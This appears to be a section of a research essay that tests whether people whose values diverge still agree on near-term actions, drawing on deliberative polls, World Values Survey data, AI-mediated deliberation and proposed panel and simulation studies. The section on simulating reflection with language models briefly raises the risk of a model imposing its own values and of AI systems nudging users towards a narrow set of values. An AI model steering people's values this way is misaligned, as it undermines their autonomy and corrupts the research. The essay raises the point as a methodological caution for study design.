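
### Goals and policies in Texas

Three of the polls that List and colleagues studied came close to measuring ends and actions separately. The Texas electricity companies SWEPCO, CPL and WTU asked customers to rank policies, such as building wind and solar plants or conserving energy, and also broader goals, such as low cost and a clean environment. The table gives the approximate chance that two participants who each had a first choice agreed on it.

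| Company | Policies, before | Policies, after | Goals, before | Goals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | 52% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| CPL | 49% | 34% | 31% | 29% |
| WTU | 54% | 28% | 29% | 25% |

Before they deliberated, people agreed more about policies than about goals, as we would expect if the same action serves different goals. After a weekend of learning and discussion, their agreement on policies had fallen sharply, while their agreement on goals had hardly changed. This counts against the idea that agreement on action survives reflection.

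The result has several possible explanations. In the SWEPCO poll, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite policy at the start, compared with 224 at the end, so some of the later disagreement may come from people who had been undecided at first. People who no longer share a favourite policy can also still agree that a particular policy would be better than doing nothing. At first 69% of the SWEPCO participants who had a favourite chose wind and solar power, and afterwards 51% chose conservation. Many who changed their minds may still have preferred new wind farms to doing nothing, but the published figures on first choices don't show this. The polls also didn't measure what people ultimately wanted, since a goal such as a reliable electricity supply is useful for many different ends.

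Even so, people may agree on a policy at first because it is the only attractive one they have heard of. Once they learn about the alternatives, their different priorities may lead them to choose different policies. Extrapolation would introduce far more alternatives than the weekend of deliberation in Texas did.

### Forty years of changing values

Surveys repeated over decades cover much longer periods than deliberative polls. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed World Values Survey responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a common scale and measured how far apart the countries' average answers were in each round. The averages moved apart on 27 of the questions.

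The largest changes were in attitudes to individual freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who said that obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Jackson and Medvedev checked whether the divergence came from new countries joining the survey, but it also appeared among the 18 countries that had taken part at least five times. The average effect was small, though, and on the questions where countries diverged most, the spread stopped growing in the later rounds. Countries in the same region also became more alike.

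People in most of these countries became richer and gained access to far more information over the period, so this is some evidence that knowledge and prosperity don't automatically bring values together. Pakistan moved in the opposite direction from Australia on obedience. The idea that some countries are further along a route the others will follow as they grow richer is a less natural explanation for this, though it might explain a country whose attitudes stayed the same.

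Social change is also very different from careful reflection. Schools, governments and religious movements affected what people learned, and each new round of the survey included people who had been children, or not yet born, during the first. The survey also measured what people thought was justifiable, so it can't show whether Australians and Pakistanis would support the same response to an epidemic. Some things seem to be good for people almost everywhere. *Positive Alignment* cites a large international study of flourishing that found universal patterns, such as the importance of social connections, and trade-offs that varied with people's circumstances.

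### Deliberation with AI

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a language model, the Habermas Machine, as a mediator. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a statement it predicted the group would endorse, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But people can endorse a statement because it is vague, so the experiment is weak evidence that they would choose the same action.

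In the same year, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to record how people's values might improve. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer difficult requests, such as one from a girl considering an abortion, and used another chatbot to ask about the values behind each answer. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which points represent values and arrows represent approved changes. This method is closer to extrapolation than an ordinary poll. However, each participant judged only single steps, and a long chain could lead somewhere that nobody at the start would approve of.

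Better ways of collecting opinions also leave open how much agreement to require. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) proposed using AI to help institutions, and eventually powerful AI systems, follow the "will of humanity", which they define as every person's considered preferences across all possible futures. They considered including only the coherent preferences, as Yudkowsky might, but included them all. They accept that someone must then choose a rule for combining those preferences, but don't say which is right.

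More recent work has extended the aims of these projects. In 2025 Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* that both AI systems and institutions need models of value that can distinguish people's lasting values from passing preferences. In 2026 *Positive Alignment* proposed letting communities decide for themselves what flourishing means. It also claimed that avoiding harm is justifiable whatever values are at stake, which bears directly on what to do now. That is plausible for some harms, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Both papers propose research and do not test whether people with different values would act alike.

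### How short these extrapolations are

Participants in Dallas discussed each of the five subjects for three hours, in a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute session with experts. The total was about 15 hours. If those 15 hours count as the first 10 metres of Moorhouse and MacAskill's 100-mile walk of reflection, the whole walk would take about 80 years at eight hours a day.

The participants in Dallas learned more facts, but they didn't become smarter or more like the people they wished they were, and nobody asked them to reconsider what makes a life good. In Yudkowsky's terms, these studies measure short-distance extrapolation. They can show which disagreements disappear quickly, but disagreements about final values may not appear until much later.

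Researchers could test the central claim more directly by recording people's long-run values separately from their present choices, and by giving people more opportunity to change those values.

### A panel that reflects for a year

The first test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could recruit a large random sample from several countries and randomly assign each person to reflect alone, reflect in a mixed group, or only answer questionnaires. Those assigned to reflect would spend several hours a week for a year reading, discussing and imagining different ways of life. Every few months, all participants would answer two kinds of question.

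- Questions about ends would ask people to rank detailed descriptions of lasting societies, including how people would live in them, who would hold power and what would be lost.
- Questions about action would ask people to rank things that a government could do now, including doing nothing. Some of these would be easy to reverse and others permanent.

Two questions can show different levels of agreement merely because they offer different numbers of options. If people choose at random, two of them will match half the time when there are two options, but only a fifth of the time when there are five. Let $A$ be the chance that two people share a favourite and $k$ the number of options. An adjusted measure is

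$$A' = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

which is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all agree. In the three Texas polls, $A'$ fell on average from 0.36 to 0.10 for policies and stayed between 0.07 and 0.08 for goals.

$A'$ measures only whether people share a favourite, so researchers should also report how many participants prefer each option to the default. If people whose long-run values diverge can still agree on what to do now, this number should stay high for at least some options even as their rankings of lasting societies move apart.

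| | Disagreement about ends grows | Disagreement about ends doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about action stays low | Supports the claim | Leaves it untested, because values didn't diverge |
| Disagreement about action grows | Counts against the claim | Suggests that the earlier agreement was shallow |

The strongest evidence against the claim would be if support for reversible emergency measures fell as fast as agreement about ends. If support fell only for permanent measures, the claim would survive in a limited form. Researchers should decide before the study how large a fall would count as failure, because otherwise almost any result could look like partial success.

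Researchers could also measure how closely people's choices follow their values. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) proposes "inter-subjective rationality" as an ideal outcome of deliberation. Roughly, people who agree about what to do should also agree about the reasons, and people who disagree about one should disagree about the other. A future surgeon and a future poet who both want to learn to read would fall short of this ideal, because they agree on the step but have different reasons for it. Researchers could still use the idea to design a test, comparing how far apart each pair of participants is in values with how far apart they are in choices. If people with different ends have reason to take the same first step, the two distances should be only weakly related for reversible steps and more strongly related for permanent ones.

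Conformity could produce false agreement. People in a group may copy one another, and may do so more readily on practical questions than on their deepest values, which would create the pattern the claim predicts. Collecting answers privately would help reduce this pressure, and the comparison with people who reflected alone would help detect it. If only the groups agreed about action, social pressure would be a likely explanation.

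Vague wording could also make people seem to agree when they don't. Nearly everyone will support "protecting future generations", so each proposal should specify what it would cost, who would pay and who would be in charge afterwards. Researchers could give half the participants a general version and half a detailed one. If fewer people support the detailed version, the difference shows how much of the agreement depended on the vague wording.

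The choice of questions matters just as much, because a researcher could find agreement by asking about asteroids and childhood diseases, or conflict by asking about abortion and national borders. A fairer method would let supporters and critics of the claim each nominate half the candidate questions, and then draw the final list from them at random.

Unanimous support in a panel wouldn't establish that the whole population agrees. If all 526 people in a random sample supported a measure, up to about 0.6% of the population could still plausibly object (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 40 million.

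### Many value functions in one model

A simulation can start with values as far apart as researchers choose, without waiting centuries to see where a panel's values end up. In the second test, researchers would model a society that makes a series of decisions, sample thousands of value functions, work out the best first action under each, and count how many have the same one. By changing one feature of the model at a time, they could see what causes agreement to break down.

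A very small version, adapted from the railway example, shows what such a test could find. The railway is again worth 1 to everybody, but it now raises the chance of cities by 10 percentage points, and people differ in how much they would lose each year in a country of cities. That yearly loss, $\ell_i$, is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and is negative for people who prefer cities. If there is a chance $r$ each year of going back to villages for good, person $i$ supports the project when

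$$1 > 0.1 \times \frac{\ell_i}{r}.$$

The table gives the share of sampled people who would support it. The last column shows the share if each person wrongly assumes that they will control all the later choices, in which case the project wouldn't affect their chances.

| Yearly chance of going back ($r$) | Support when others may control later choices | Support when each person assumes control |
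|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 75% | 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50.5% | 100% |

When the result is easy to undo, everyone supports the project despite having different long-run goals. As the result becomes more permanent, support falls towards 50%, the share of the population that wants cities anyway. A researcher who let every simulated person control the future would find complete agreement at every level of permanence and might conclude that permanence doesn't matter.

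A longer wait before the contest over the country's future makes agreement easier only if any advantage gained today fades in the meantime. Suppose $r$ is 1%. If the project's effect on the chances lasts until the contest, 55% support the project however long the wait. If the effect wears off by 5% a year, support rises to 64% when the contest is 20 years away and to 100% when it is 50 years away.

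A serious test would need many more kinds of society, many more actions, and realistic values. Random rewards, like those in the theorem of Turner and colleagues, are a poor guide to what people want. Researchers could start with real people's answers from the panel or the World Values Survey, then increase the differences between them in stages to imitate divergence. They should report common best actions, common improvements and common objections separately, because results for the three can differ greatly in the same model.

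The claim would fail this test if, with realistic values and rivals who may control later choices, agreement on reversible first steps fell as quickly as agreement on permanent ones. The claim would also be weaker if agreement depended on having few actions to choose from, as agreement on the best action did in the epidemic example. A simulation that offers only "act" or "do nothing" has the same weakness as a vaguely worded survey question.

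An easy environment can produce agreement just as an easy question can, because whoever writes the model decides how much everyone gains from the shared good and can make that gain large enough for everyone to agree. Critics of the claim should therefore design some of the environments, and the results should cover a wide range of sizes for both the shared good and the shift in power. The sample can also introduce conformity. If most of the value functions come from one country, or from people who copied one another's answers, they will agree for reasons unrelated to the structure of the decision.

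### Reflection simulated with language models

The third test would use language models to simulate what the panel can't observe. Researchers would first interview real people at length about their lives, beliefs and hopes. A model would then predict how each person would respond to hundreds of arguments and imagined experiences, and researchers would regularly ask the simulated person the panel's questions about ends and actions. They could simulate the equivalent of decades of reflection for thousands of people.

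The model might replace people's values with its own, which would make simulated people converge even if the real ones would not. *Positive Alignment* warns that AI systems designed to help people flourish can contain hidden assumptions about what is good and push users towards a limited set of values. To check for this, researchers could run the same arguments on a blank simulation, with no interview at the start. If simulated Agrarians and simulated Urbanists both drift towards the blank simulation's opinions, the model is probably the cause. Researchers could also repeat the test with models from different developers, though models trained on similar text may have the same bias.

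Safety training creates a more specific problem because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and recent models refuse more than 97% of them, according to *Positive Alignment*. The claim predicts that people will agree on preventing obvious harm, so a model that refuses to speak for someone who would welcome the harm will confirm the prediction whatever that person would really think. The test should include real people with unusual and unpleasant values, and researchers should check that the model can reproduce their present answers before using it to simulate their reflection.

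The order of the arguments matters as well. A person who hears the case for equality before the case for tradition might end up somewhere different from a person who hears them the other way round. Researchers should run each simulated person many times with the same arguments in different orders. Let $B$ be the variance in final answers between different people, after averaging over orders, and let $W$ be the average variance between runs of the same person. The share of the variation that belongs to the person is then

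$$\frac{B}{B + W}.$$

If $B$ is 1 and $W$ is 3, three quarters of the variation comes from the order of the arguments, and we can't use the simulation to predict where any particular person would end up. Some of that variation might come from a flaw in the model, such as a bias toward the last argument it was given. But people might also be sensitive to the order of arguments, in which case their extrapolated values would have a great deal of what Yudkowsky called spread. Even then, a person could consistently support the same actions. If one simulated person reached ten different ideals in ten runs but supported the same emergency measure every time, that would be striking evidence for the claim.

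The result would count against the claim if simulated people whose long-run values diverged also came to reject one another's reversible measures, across several models and many orderings of the arguments. If everyone converged on the same long-run values, or if the blank simulation predicted everyone's final answers, the test would not be valid evidence for either side.

As in the panel, vague wording and easy questions could hide disagreement, and a model is better than most people at writing a vague statement that suits everyone. Each simulated person should therefore have to rank specific actions. Conformity is easier to control here than among real people, because researchers can compare the answers simulated people give before seeing one another's with the answers they give after talking.

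Above all, the simulations need to be checked against people. Before a deliberative poll, researchers could interview the participants, simulate the weekend's deliberation and publish predictions of how each person's answers will change. They would need a new poll, since the results of America in One Room may be in a model's training data. If the simulation can't predict the effects of 15 hours of reflection better than a guess that nobody will change their mind, there is no reason to trust its predictions about a thousand years. Even if it does better, the longer prediction will remain uncertain, because nobody has reflected for long enough to check it.
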